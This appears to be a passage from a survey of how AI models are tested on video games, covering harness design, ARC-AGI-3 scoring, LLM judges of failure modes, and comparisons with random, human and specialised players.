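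The most visible difference is the action interface. The PlayerBench harness accepts keyboard and mouse commands with optional durations, while GameWorld's harness accepts semantic actions in this comparison. Changing only the interface made little difference to the five models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, so it probably does not explain a loss of 14 points unless GLM-5.3-Flash is unusually sensitive to it. The harnesses also differ in their history and reply format. The reply format is a plausible cause because an earlier GLM model had the highest rate of invalid replies in GameWorld. Counting GLM-5.3-Flash's invalid replies with each harness would test this explanation.

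Equal step limits also do not guarantee equal playing time, because PlayerBench actions can last much longer than GameWorld's. A model that holds a key for several seconds can cover far more of a level in 100 steps, but goes longer without a new screenshot. The PlayerBench harness would therefore benefit only models that use long holds well.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

The largest published effects of changing the harness come from a set of abstract puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, introduced them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid where each cell has one of 16 colours. The player can press five keys, undo an action or click on a cell, although most games allow only some of these. Nothing changes between actions, so reaction time doesn't matter.

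Unlike PlayerBench or GameWorld, ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no description of the rules or the goal. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in harder levels. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games so that prior knowledge wouldn't help much. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included it only if at least two finished it on first contact.

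The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, then for a model no faster than the baseline the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would earn 1%, but the harness stops a model at five times the human median. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Playing faster than the human baseline earns a small bonus, but the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

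The total therefore depends on how many actions a model takes as well as how many levels it finishes, so it is not the share of games solved. A model that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. A harness that makes a model rediscover rules it already knew can lower the score sharply even if the model finishes every level.

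At its release, ARC-AGI-3 was almost entirely out of reach. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of four frontier models, at 0.50%.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the semi-private set, 55 games that it keeps from the public but has to send to model providers during testing. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which replaces a conversation that gets too long with a shorter summary.

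The scores and costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score / cost | Provider Adapter: score / cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% / $26,098 | 98.6% / $17,332 | +35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% / $37,317 | 98.4% / $18,147 | +39.1 |
| High | 54.8% / $40,705 | 99.9% / $18,817 | +45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% / $48,090 | 98.4% / $19,285 | +59.8 |
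| Low | 17.5% / $38,166 | 98.0% / $21,298 | +80.5 |
| None | 35.2% / $49,791 | 96.7% / $23,457 | +61.5 |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each harness, but those scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the harnesses differ by 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize uses a single run for each condition, so differences of a point or two between the adapter scores mean little, but the gap between the harnesses is too large and consistent to be luck.

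The harness also changes how much reasoning effort appears to matter. Scores range over 45 points with the Standard harness and about 3 with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra plays nearly as well with reasoning effort set to none as at higher settings, but a tester who used only the Standard harness would conclude that it needs long reasoning to play these games.

With the Standard harness, Astra does better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because the harness keeps the visible reply but discards hidden reasoning, and a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the reply. Comparing the lengths of the visible notes at the two settings would be a simple check.

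OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports the 99.9% score and states in a footnote that the test used OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. The same table lists 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that score came from ARC Prize's official harness. The 92-point difference therefore reflects both a better model and a different harness. Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness is the fairer comparison, and it is still about 55 points above Sol's score, provided that the official harness did not change between the two tests.

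These scores probably don't come from playing from screenshots. In July 2026, OpenAI described the frames in ARC-AGI-3 as text, and ARC Prize accepts models that cannot process images. Astra most likely read each frame as a grid of symbols. The results show how much a harness can matter over a long series of actions, but not that the same change would help a model that struggles to see where things are.

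### What the model lost between actions

OpenAI had tested the two settings earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). On the 25 public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness. With OpenAI's harness, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated from game logs that an average human tester would score 48%.

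The official harness included the model's past moves and short notes on them in its input, but not the private reasoning behind them. A model might spend several actions working out that a red block moves only when a blue one is beside it. If its visible reply doesn't state this rule, the model has to infer it again from the record of moves.

Older parts of that record also disappeared. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. A single frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for

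$$\frac{175{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 42 \text{ frames}$$

The real number is lower, because the conversation contains other text and some actions return several frames of animation. In one public game, people need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level. Even a model that played as efficiently could have lost the level's first frames by the time it finished, along with everything from the previous five levels.

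According to OpenAI, the model spent less time on each action and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained. Adding compaction improved the score further and reduced the output. But the published scores are for both changes together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

The result seems to conflict with the finding that full transcripts hurt play in AtariBench, but the two tests differ in what the model has to remember. AtariBench prompts explain the game, and a frame from ten seconds ago is little help in locating a projectile now. In ARC-AGI-3, a rule learned in the first level may be essential in the fifth. The AtariBench transcript also contained mostly raw frames and short replies, while OpenAI's harness preserved the conclusions the model had drawn from what it saw, which can be useful even when a full record of frames is not.

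PlayerBench's harness also drops a model's reasoning after each step and keeps a one-sentence note. Reasoning effort had little effect on untrained models there. Given the Astra results, some of those models may have reasoned usefully but been unable to build on that reasoning at the next step. The Astra results do not establish this, because PlayerBench gives the rules in the prompt and the reasoning-effort test did not include Astra.

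### Harnesses with added parts

A harness can also help a model see the screen, remember earlier play or check its decisions. *lmgame-Bench* has separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning. The perception module converts the screen into text, and the memory module carries forward recent play and reflections on it. Instead of comparing whole harnesses, a tester can run an ablation by removing one module and running the same game again. The related *General Modular Harness* paper reports that memory mattered most in long puzzles and perception in arcade games with cluttered screens.

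If adding a perception module greatly improves a model's score, the model could probably choose good moves once it knew what was on the screen. The higher score measures play from a written description, so it should not replace the score from plain screenshots in a test of vision.

The verifier in HumanCLAW is the second check on each proposed movement. It addresses a different weakness, the spatial errors that build up over a long episode. For example, it checks whether a step would lead into an obstacle, or whether the body has reached the target or is in a position to sit down. It can accept the movement or replace it with another from the same list.

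However, the verifier can also reject a good movement. Siyao and colleagues designed HumanCLAW so that a failure reflects a bad decision rather than a loss of balance, but with the verifier in place, that decision depends on both the planner and the verifier. Attributing a failure to the planner alone requires the record of what it originally proposed.

Other harnesses let the model build its own tools. In ARC Prize's tests with the PRO-LONG harness, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the movement of patrols, and another to check those predictions against the game. A harness without code execution would not have revealed this capability. But the human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of a model with its tools and does not compare them directly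 with the human baseline.

*The Duck*, one of the winning entries for a 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition prize, combines several of these ideas. The model can write code, view the board as an image or as text, and zoom in on regions. The harness deletes the oldest messages when the conversation grows too long. According to ARC Prize, its developers credit its gains to images and better underlying models. A harness can thus do well despite deleting old messages, perhaps because the model has other ways to keep or recover the relevant information.

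Long games such as *Minecraft* also require players to recall old information. A player may find a village, leave to mine iron and want to return hours later. A harness with stored-frame memory could save a screenshot of the village with its time and location, then add it to the prompt when the model searches for the village. This avoids sending thousands of old frames at every step, but the screenshot may be out of date. A chest that was full in the picture may now be empty, and models sometimes treat old frames as current. A fair test would compare retrieved frames with the same number of randomly chosen old ones, to check whether any benefit comes from good retrieval or just from extra images.

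OpenAI describes a comparable feature for text in Codex, its coding tool. Astra can keep notes after its context fills up and search earlier parts of the work for details the notes omitted.

### Help that works only in some games

A part added to a harness can contain knowledge about the games themselves. To find out how well such additions transfer to other games, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while working with three public ARC-AGI-3 games. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen.

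The results varied widely between games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the same harness. Averaging the two would suggest a moderate benefit, which neither game showed.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that neither reading the frames nor the format of the interface limits frontier models. The score of 97.1% supports this for the game where the harness worked, because it shows that Opus 4.6 could read those frames well enough to play once it had a suitable strategy. The game with two zeros does not support it, because the model might have failed there for any reason, including not understanding the frames.

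A harness can even contain the solution. The foundation released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made, which doesn't require a model to understand anything. A hand-written strategy for a familiar kind of puzzle is a less extreme case, but it can also move some of the problem-solving from the model to the tester.

### Playthroughs as case reports

Some of the most striking results come from single playthroughs of commercial games. Like a detailed medical case report on one patient, a single playthrough can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

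GPT-6 Astra finished *Portal*, a first-person puzzle game, in 23 hours and 43 minutes at a cost of $571. The run shows that the model can complete a long three-dimensional game with the harness it used. Because the game paused while the model was thinking, the run does not show that Astra could do so in real time, and its duration is not comparable with a person's playing time.

Astra also played *Minecraft* for 141 hours using ordinary mouse and keyboard input rather than a list of named commands, which makes such a long run a demanding test of control. But because *Minecraft* is open-ended, hours of play don't measure success. The result depends on which goals the tester set before the run and which of them the model reached.

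GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, beat *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that supplied only visual information. It also beat *Slay the Spire*, a card game, by operating a computer through Codex, and completed a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its training data could not have included a guide to that exact challenge, although knowledge of the first game may well have helped.

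One success is enough to disprove a claim that a model cannot do something at all. OpenAI used these playthroughs in this way when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score looked odd for a model that could finish a long *Pokémon* game, so the company examined the harness. The playthroughs were a good reason to investigate, but they did not prove that the harness was at fault, since the games differ in many ways.

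A single success says very little about the success rate. If a model succeeds in its only attempt, an exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Ten successes in ten independent attempts would raise the lower limit to

$$0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

or 69%. Even the wide interval for one attempt assumes that the tester would have published a failure. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and ten people each try once, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will have a success to show.

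Retries within a run also matter, because many games let the player return to a recent checkpoint after dying. If each try is independent and has a 5% chance of getting a model past a difficult section, the model has about a 95% chance of passing within 60 tries. Finishing the game may then reflect many retries and a large budget as much as skill. Publishing the number of deaths and reloads would help readers distinguish the two.

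A playthrough also cannot be used to rank models unless the other models attempt the same game with the same harness, budget and rules on outside help. It does not show how the model would do in other games either, since people tend to choose famous games with many guides. A playthrough is most informative when the tester states the goal in advance and publishes the complete recording, including any human intervention and all failed attempts.

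### A bare harness or a strong one

Testers disagree about which harness best measures a model's ability. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the ARC Prize Foundation argues for giving models as little help as possible. Human players can solve the games without preparation, so a model with comparable general intelligence should not need a program built for the task. A carefully engineered harness would partly measure its designer's intelligence. Using the same prompt for all models also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

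The foundation describes this as testing without a harness, but in the sense used here even a bare setup has one, because a program still has to send the frames, execute the actions and decide what to keep. The same harness can suit some models better than others. For example, OpenAI trains its models to use reasoning from earlier turns, and deleting that reasoning puts them in a situation they rarely encounter in the company's products.

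OpenAI therefore recommends testing models with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. This is a sensible way to find out what users of those products can expect, but OpenAI also benefits because these settings raise its scores. If every company chooses its own settings, differences in scores may reflect their memory systems more than their models, and outside testers may be unable to inspect those systems.

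In comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every user of the company's API. He acknowledges that this can make comparisons between companies less equal, but considers it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

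By this standard, retained reasoning and compaction are acceptable, but a maze strategy written for ARC-AGI-3 is not. The boundary may shift. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper points out that asking models to reason step by step began as an outside technique and later became part of commercial models. It predicts that other general ideas from harnesses will follow the same path.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them separately. Astra's 62.7% is better for comparing models through a common minimal interface, while its 99.9% is better evidence of what it can do with its normal memory. With only the lower score, readers might have attributed a limit of the setup to the model.

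## Diagnostic tests of why models fail

A model playing *Breakout* can miss the ball because it overlooked the ball, misjudged the ball's direction, read the screen correctly but chose a bad move, or chose a good move but wrote the wrong command. The score is the same in each case. Researchers have tried to tell these failures apart mainly by asking models closed questions about frames from play and by having another model review recorded turns and label the mistakes. Both methods suggest that models often misread motion in Atari games, but neither measures how many points the models lose as a result.

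### Closed questions about frames

Fu and colleagues wrote questions about ten of the AtariBench games, using frames from real runs. Each game has two perception questions, two motion questions and one decision question. The decision question comes in a short version and a long version that adds the game's planning guidelines, which makes 60 variants in all. Each model answered every variant five times.

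In *Fishing Derby*, two players lower lines to catch fish. The questions for this game illustrate each type, and the fish they refer to is the deepest one in the left half of the sea.

| Type | Question | Choices | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: detection | How many yellow fish are there? | 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 25% |
| Perception: spatial | Is the left player's line to the left or right of the fish? | 2 | 50% |
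| Motion: target | Which way is the fish moving? | 2 | 50% |
| Motion: own object | Which way is the left player's line moving? | Eight directions or still | 11% |
| Decision | Which way should the line move next to catch the fish? | 2 | 50% |

Across the 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting, accuracy ranged from 61% to 100% on perception, 47% to 74% on motion, and 48% to 94% on decisions.

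| Model (reasoning) | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (off) | 88% | 51% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (on) | 85% | 47% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (default) | 93% | 54% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | 98% | 64% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) | 99% | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 91% | 74% | 94% |
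| GPT-5.4 (high) | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (low) | 61% | 65% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 65% | 72% | 67% |

All the Gemini and GPT settings did better on perception than on motion, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

The columns are hard to compare with each other because guessing succeeds more often on some questions than on others. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of $c$, its accuracy is $A = k + (1 - k)c$, and therefore

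$$k = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

If the other nine games offered as many choices as *Fishing Derby*, guessing would give about 31% on motion and 50% on decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort scored 65% on both, but by this formula it answered only about 50% of the motion questions and 30% of the decision questions without guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning scored 48% on decisions, no better than guessing.

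The number of distinct questions is also small. At 60% accuracy on motion, the standard error is about 5 points if all 100 replies are independent, but 11 points if a model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. The 31-point gap between perception and motion for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort is probably real, but the 5-point gap between that model and GPT-5.4 on motion may be due to chance.

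A model can also answer a decision question correctly without understanding the motion. If the fish is far to the left of the line, the line should move left whichever way the fish is swimming. This may be one reason GPT-5.4 at low effort scored 94% on decision questions but 74% on motion questions. The questions also name the object that matters, whereas a model playing the game has to pick it out. So although a wrong answer is good evidence of a weakness, a model that answers correctly might still miss the same thing during a game.

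### A judge for recorded turns

To study mistakes during play, Fu and colleagues sampled 300 turns by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model and game, they took the run with the score closest to the median and picked five turns from it at random. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each turn from the frames and text the player had received, the player's stated reasoning and actions, and what happened next, without being told which model was playing. It first labeled whether the turn contained an observable failure, then assigned each failure one main category. Losing points or a life did not count as a failure by itself.

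The judge found failures in 106 turns.

| Main category | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and trajectory prediction | 41 | 38.7% |
| Decision and control | 27 | 25.5% |
| Spatial relations | 19 | 17.9% |
| Visual perception | 15 | 14.2% |
| Exploration | 3 | 2.8% |
| Understanding of the task or rules | 1 | 0.9% |

In one motion failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the *Breakout* ball as moving down and right when it was moving down and left, then moved the paddle right five times. In a perception failure in *Time Pilot*, a model mistook the player's aircraft for an enemy. Decision and control failures include turns in which the plan was plausible but the actions did not carry it out.

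Motion is the largest category, but its lead is uncertain. If motion failures and decision failures were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 27 would still occur about 11% of the time. The categories are also hard to separate. The test that re-sent prompts with only the current frame suggested that some spatial errors may come from mistaking old frames for the present.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

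A wrong description matters only if it affects play. In *Name This Game*, GPT-5.4 wrote that no shark was visible when a white shark was on the screen, but it still moved and fired reasonably.

In Fu and colleagues' comparison of reasoning effort, the judge attributed 66 of GPT-5.4's 100 failed turns to a wrong estimate of positions or motion. In 46 of those turns, the wrong estimate led to a wrong or clearly inferior action.

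This 70% rate applies only to turns the judge had already labelled as failures. Harmless misreadings are probably less likely to appear in that sample, so the rate for all misreadings may be lower.

In a separate review, the judge attributed 22.4% of failures to reliance on outdated text in the two weaker settings, GPT-5.4 Mini (low) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (off), and 4.9% in the two stronger ones, GPT-5.4 (high) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (low). The judge applied this label only when the model followed an earlier text cue that conflicted with the current screen, not when it merely repeated an action or misjudged motion. As shares of all sampled turns, the rates are 12.5% and 1.7%, a gap that is unlikely to be chance if the turns are independent. Because the settings differ in both model and reasoning effort, the comparison does not show which of the two reduces this reliance.

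### How far to trust the judge

As a check, the judge answered the closed questions and got 93% right (88% on perception, 93% on motion and 98% on decisions), compared with 86.3% for the best tested player, GPT-5.4 at low effort. The judge can therefore usually read Atari frames when a question tells it what to look for.

Labelling a failure differs from answering a closed question, which has a known answer such as "left". If a model misplaces the ball and also abandons its own plan, the judge has to decide which mistake mattered more, and there is no answer key because nobody replayed the turn with one of the mistakes corrected. Seeing what happened next helps the judge spot bad moves, but it may also make a reasonable gamble look like an error. Even a small error rate matters. If 200 of the 300 turns were sound and the judge wrongly found a failure in 7% of those sound turns, it would add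 14 false failures to the count.

Comparing a judge's labels with human labels is a more direct check. *V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test in which models watch demonstration videos and then play. People who had not seen the judge's labels reviewed 333 recorded runs and agreed with 95% of its decisions. This supports the labels much better, although people and a model can be wrong in the same way about why a player failed. The paper describes the labels as attributions from visible behaviour, not measurements of what happens inside the model.

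Their judge assigns each poor run to the earliest stage that explains it: learning from the video, reading the current screen, planning, or submitting the chosen action. Reading the screen was the most common problem for Qwen3.5-397B (45% of runs, against 24% for planning), while planning was the most common for Gemini 3.6 Flash (41%, against 24% for reading the screen). Errors in submitting the action explained less than 2% of runs for all three models that the judge reviewed.

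These shares are not comparable with AtariBench's, because a run with both a misread screen and a bad plan counts as a screen-reading failure under the earliest-stage rule, while AtariBench's judge could choose either. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which studies navigation agents, also attributes each failure to the earliest error, but only after separate checks have identified which errors led to the failure.

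### Loops, early stops and other visible failures

Some labels describe what a model did rather than why. For VisGym, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract bad behaviours from recorded episodes and a program to group them. After examining the most common groups by hand, they settled on four categories:

- action looping, such as making the same swap in a jigsaw six times in a row;
- state mismanagement, such as returning to a wall that the model has already hit;
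- early termination, when the model gives up or stops before reaching the goal;
- failure to use visual information, such as continuing to rotate an object away from its target.

GPT-4.1 then labelled each episode, with more than one label allowed. Over 60% of episodes contained action looping, and the figure was 87% for the small computer-use model UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Looping could have several causes. A model may repeat a move because it does not detect that nothing changed, does not retain its last attempt, or cannot generate a better one.

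The frequency of a failure label is a poor measure of its importance, as an ablation by Wang and colleagues shows. When they removed the text feedback about the effects of actions, success fell, even though looping, state mismanagement and early termination all became less common. They conclude that their categories probably miss some kinds of failure.

Varghese and colleagues inspected individual PlaySuite runs with a tool that overlays the model's replies and the scoring judge's findings on the gameplay video. They list failures such as misread text, inaccurate clicks and unsupported keys, but do not count them. One run can contain several. In *Goob*, Gemma-3 pressed the wrong key. It also located a spike and an enemy correctly but reported a coin on the wrong side of the screen. In another game, Qwen2.5-VL started play, detected no enemies or obstacles, treated the game as over and waited.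 Such cases help identify what can go wrong and what to count in a larger study.

### Does misreading motion lose games?

The evidence that models lose at Atari because they misjudge motion is mixed. They do badly on the motion questions, and motion is the judge's largest category, but accuracy on these questions does not closely match how well models play. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on motion, yet Gemini and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks in the games. Claude's weaker perception may have held it back.

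The judge also relies partly on the player's stated reasoning, which may not have produced the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a grid world that a program described to the model in text. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

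The reasoning did affect the moves, though. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the chosen moves followed the transplanted text. A false statement about a ball can therefore contribute to a bad move, but finding both in the same turn does not prove that it did. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a driving model, whose driving was not consistently better when its reasoning was better.

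Asking factual questions about the same situation in which the model has to act would be more informative than comparing average accuracies. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) pairs each decision with separate factual questions about the same state. Every strong system erred mainly by choosing the wrong action despite getting the facts right. In *VLAN* (2026), a navigation test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the wrong obstacle and failed in 63.4% of runs, and named the right one but still failed in 23.3%. The failures in the second group are not all bad decisions, because a model can identify an obstacle without locating it precisely.

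Counting errors also ignores how many points each error loses. If each of the 41 motion failures lost one point and each of the 15 perception failures lost five, perception would account for more lost points, 75 against 41. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of inventory management, addresses this by comparing the model with a reference player that has the same information and acts on it well. AtariBench has no such reference player, and its sample is small. Gemini 3.1 Pro averages about 140 turns per run, so five turns are less than 4% of one run. Fu and colleagues therefore call the results descriptive and warn against using them to rank models or estimate failure rates.

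### Changing what the model can see

Researchers can test a suspected cause by removing it and checking whether play improves. Wang and colleagues did this for perception by redrawing four VisGym puzzles in text characters. GPT-5's success rate was often three or four times as high with text as with images, which suggests that reading the image was its main obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and changed little on the other two. The open-weight models struggled with both formats, so better vision alone would probably not have been enough.

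The text versions were imperfect substitutes for the images. In *Matchstick Equation*, every model did much better with the image, probably because the text characters distorted the digits.

A second VisGym experiment used a yes-or-no question to link a failure to a perceptual error. Showing models a picture of the solved puzzle helped on average, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with it on two of the five tasks and often stopped before the puzzle matched the picture. Wang and colleagues then showed Gemini pairs of starting and solved images and asked whether the two looked exactly the same. Gemini wrongly answered yes for 80% and 57% of pairs from those two tasks, but for at most 18% from the other three.

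A similar test for motion would add the ball's true direction to every *Breakout* prompt and compare the scores with those from prompts that instead contain an uninformative sentence of the same length. The difference would estimate how many points the model gains from better information about motion.

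## Comparisons with random play, people and specialised programs

Testers compare models with other players on the same games because a score of 40% progress does not by itself show whether the game was easy, whether anyone could finish the task, or how well a person would do. Random play shows how many points a player can get without skill. Human scores show what a player can achieve by watching the screen and using the ordinary controls. A high score from an agent or program built for a single game shows that the controls allow that score, even if no multimodal model has reached it.

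### What random play earns

Random play can score well in games where most moves do no harm. The table gives average scores from the 2025 version of *lmgame-Bench* for a random player and three models of that time playing without the added modules.

| Game | Random play | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2048* | 100.4 | 70.4 | 114.2 | 120.5 |
| *Candy Crush* | 116.5 | 59.0 | 126.3 | 177.3 |
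| *Tetris* | 10.2 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | 987.0 | 1,028.3 | 1,430.0 | 1,025.3 |
| *Sokoban* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o scored 70.4 points in *2048*, worse than random play. Without the random scores, this would look like partial competence. A model can do worse than random if it repeats a move that no longer changes anything, while a random player soon tries another. Among models that accept images, 60% of runs beat random play without the modules and 86.7% did with them.

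The random score also depends on which actions the random player can choose from. In *GameVerse*, for example, choosing from a list of sensible commands raised the random player's score in *Angry Birds* from 0 to 7.4. For a fair comparison, the random player needs the same action space, action lengths and step budget as the model.

The main results for GameWorld and PlayerBench include people but no random player, which makes some of the scores hard to interpret. In GameWorld's eight runner games, all 18 combinations of model and interface that Ouyang and colleagues tested made between 49.0% and 55.6% progress. These scores would show a real but similar ability to dodge obstacles if random play made 5% progress, but would be only slightly better than chance if it made 45%.

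### Placing a score between two reference players

Raw scores from different games have different scales, so testers often convert them using two reference players. If $R$ is the player's average score in a game, the normalised score is

$$Z = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

The normalised score is 0 for a player no better than random and 1 for a player that matches the reference. Suppose random play earns 20 points, a strong reference player earns 120 and a model earns 70. The model's normalised score is (70 − 20)/(120 − 20) = 0.5. If the tester had used a weak reference player that earns only 60, the model's score would be (70 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 1.25, and it would appear to be better than an expert even though it still earned 70 points.

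This happens in *From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which used the normalised score for eight browser games. In its system, PlaySmith, a multimodal model studies recorded play and writes a program, which then plays without calling the model. The reference player is a fixed controller that can read the game's internal state. For five of the games, the table shows the best of the programs written by eight models.

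| Game | Random | Reference | Best program | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fruit Catcher* | 30.6 | 267.3 | 469.1 | 1.85 |
| *Little Ski* | 46.2 | 164.5 | 223.5 | 1.50 |
| *Doodle Jump* | 100.8 | 2,584.9 | 3,672.8 | 1.44 |
| *Asteroids* | 440.0 | 6,020.0 | 4,160.0 | 0.67 |
| *Flappy Bird* | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.58 |

The controller was not a strong player in every game, even with access to the internal state. Tong and colleagues say their two reference players set the scale and are not limits on performance.

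Games with a weak reference player can dominate an average of normalised scores. The programs written by the model Kimi K3 have a mean normalised score of 0.44 over the eight games, but *Fruit Catcher* and *Little Ski* account for 88% of the total. Capping each game's score at 1 would lower the mean to 0.30, but it would also hide a real lead over the reference player, so it is better to publish the raw scores alongside the average.

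The scale is also unstable when the two reference scores are close together. In *Flappy Bird* they are four points apart, so one extra point raises the normalised score by 0.25.

### Checking that a game separates the models

Even with a sensible scoring rule, a game is a poor test if every model scores about the same or if luck outweighs the differences between models. Fu and colleagues used two statistics to check the 20 AtariBench games for these problems.

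The effect size $d$ is the gap between two average scores, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{R}_1 - \bar{R}_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of scores between runs of the same player. The variance share $\eta^2$, which applies to any number of players, is the fraction of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the players' averages rather than between runs of the same player.

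In the feedback experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points in *Breakout* and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.3, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.8. This gives an effect size of $d \approx 2.7$ and a variance share of $\eta^2 \approx 0.67$, so the game separates these two models clearly. In *Air Raid* they averaged 225 and 255, respectively, but the pooled standard deviation was about 115. The effect size is only about 0.3 and the variance share 0.02, so ten runs give almost no evidence of which model is better.

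For each game, Fu and colleagues applied three checks, treating each model at each reasoning effort as a separate setting:

- **Best against random:** the best setting beats random play with $d \geq 0.8$, and the difference is statistically significant.
- **Top against bottom:** the top quarter of the settings beats the bottom quarter with $d \geq 0.8$.
- **All settings:** the averages differ significantly across all the settings and random play, with $\eta^2 \geq 0.14$.

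Eighteen games passed at least two checks, which Fu and colleagues call strongly separable. The other two passed one.

The top-against-bottom check has no significance test, so a game that passed only this check might have done so by chance. If every setting played equally well and had ten runs, and the tester ranked the settings by those same runs, the top and bottom quarters would still differ by close to 0.8 standard deviations on average through luck alone. The evidence is better for the 18 strongly separable games, because each must have passed at least one check with a significance test.

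Fu and colleagues describe the 20 games as "retained" in the suite, which suggests that they kept games partly because they passed, so the result does not mean that 90% of Atari games would separate these models. A gap between models also does not establish what a game measures, since it could come from a misunderstood control as easily as from poor motion perception.

### Agents trained on one game

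For 16 of the AtariBench games, Fu and colleagues found publicly released agents, each of which had learned a single game through reinforcement learning, which means repeated practice with the score as feedback. In ten 30-second runs per game, these agents ranked first in 14 games. Their average rank was 1.19, which implies that they came second or third in the other two.

The models' scores are therefore well below what a player can achieve in 30 seconds with the same controls. The comparison does not show how much of this gap a model could close without practice, because each agent has played its own game many times, while the models have only a page of instructions and a few recent clips. The newest models tested are from the generation of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so the results may not hold for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

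*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025), an older comparison, shows how much the result depends on how long the specialised agent has trained. It compared GPT-4o with Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent, at several stages of Rainbow's training, using seven Atari games in which points are rare. GPT-4o received four frames and a list of actions, but no explanation of the rules.

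| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 2.5 million | Rainbow, 25 million | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 21 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 29.6 |
| *Gravitar* | 500 | 64 | 199 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 0 | 50 | 544 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall* | −158 | −26 | −7 | −7 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | −1,000 | 503 | 125 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
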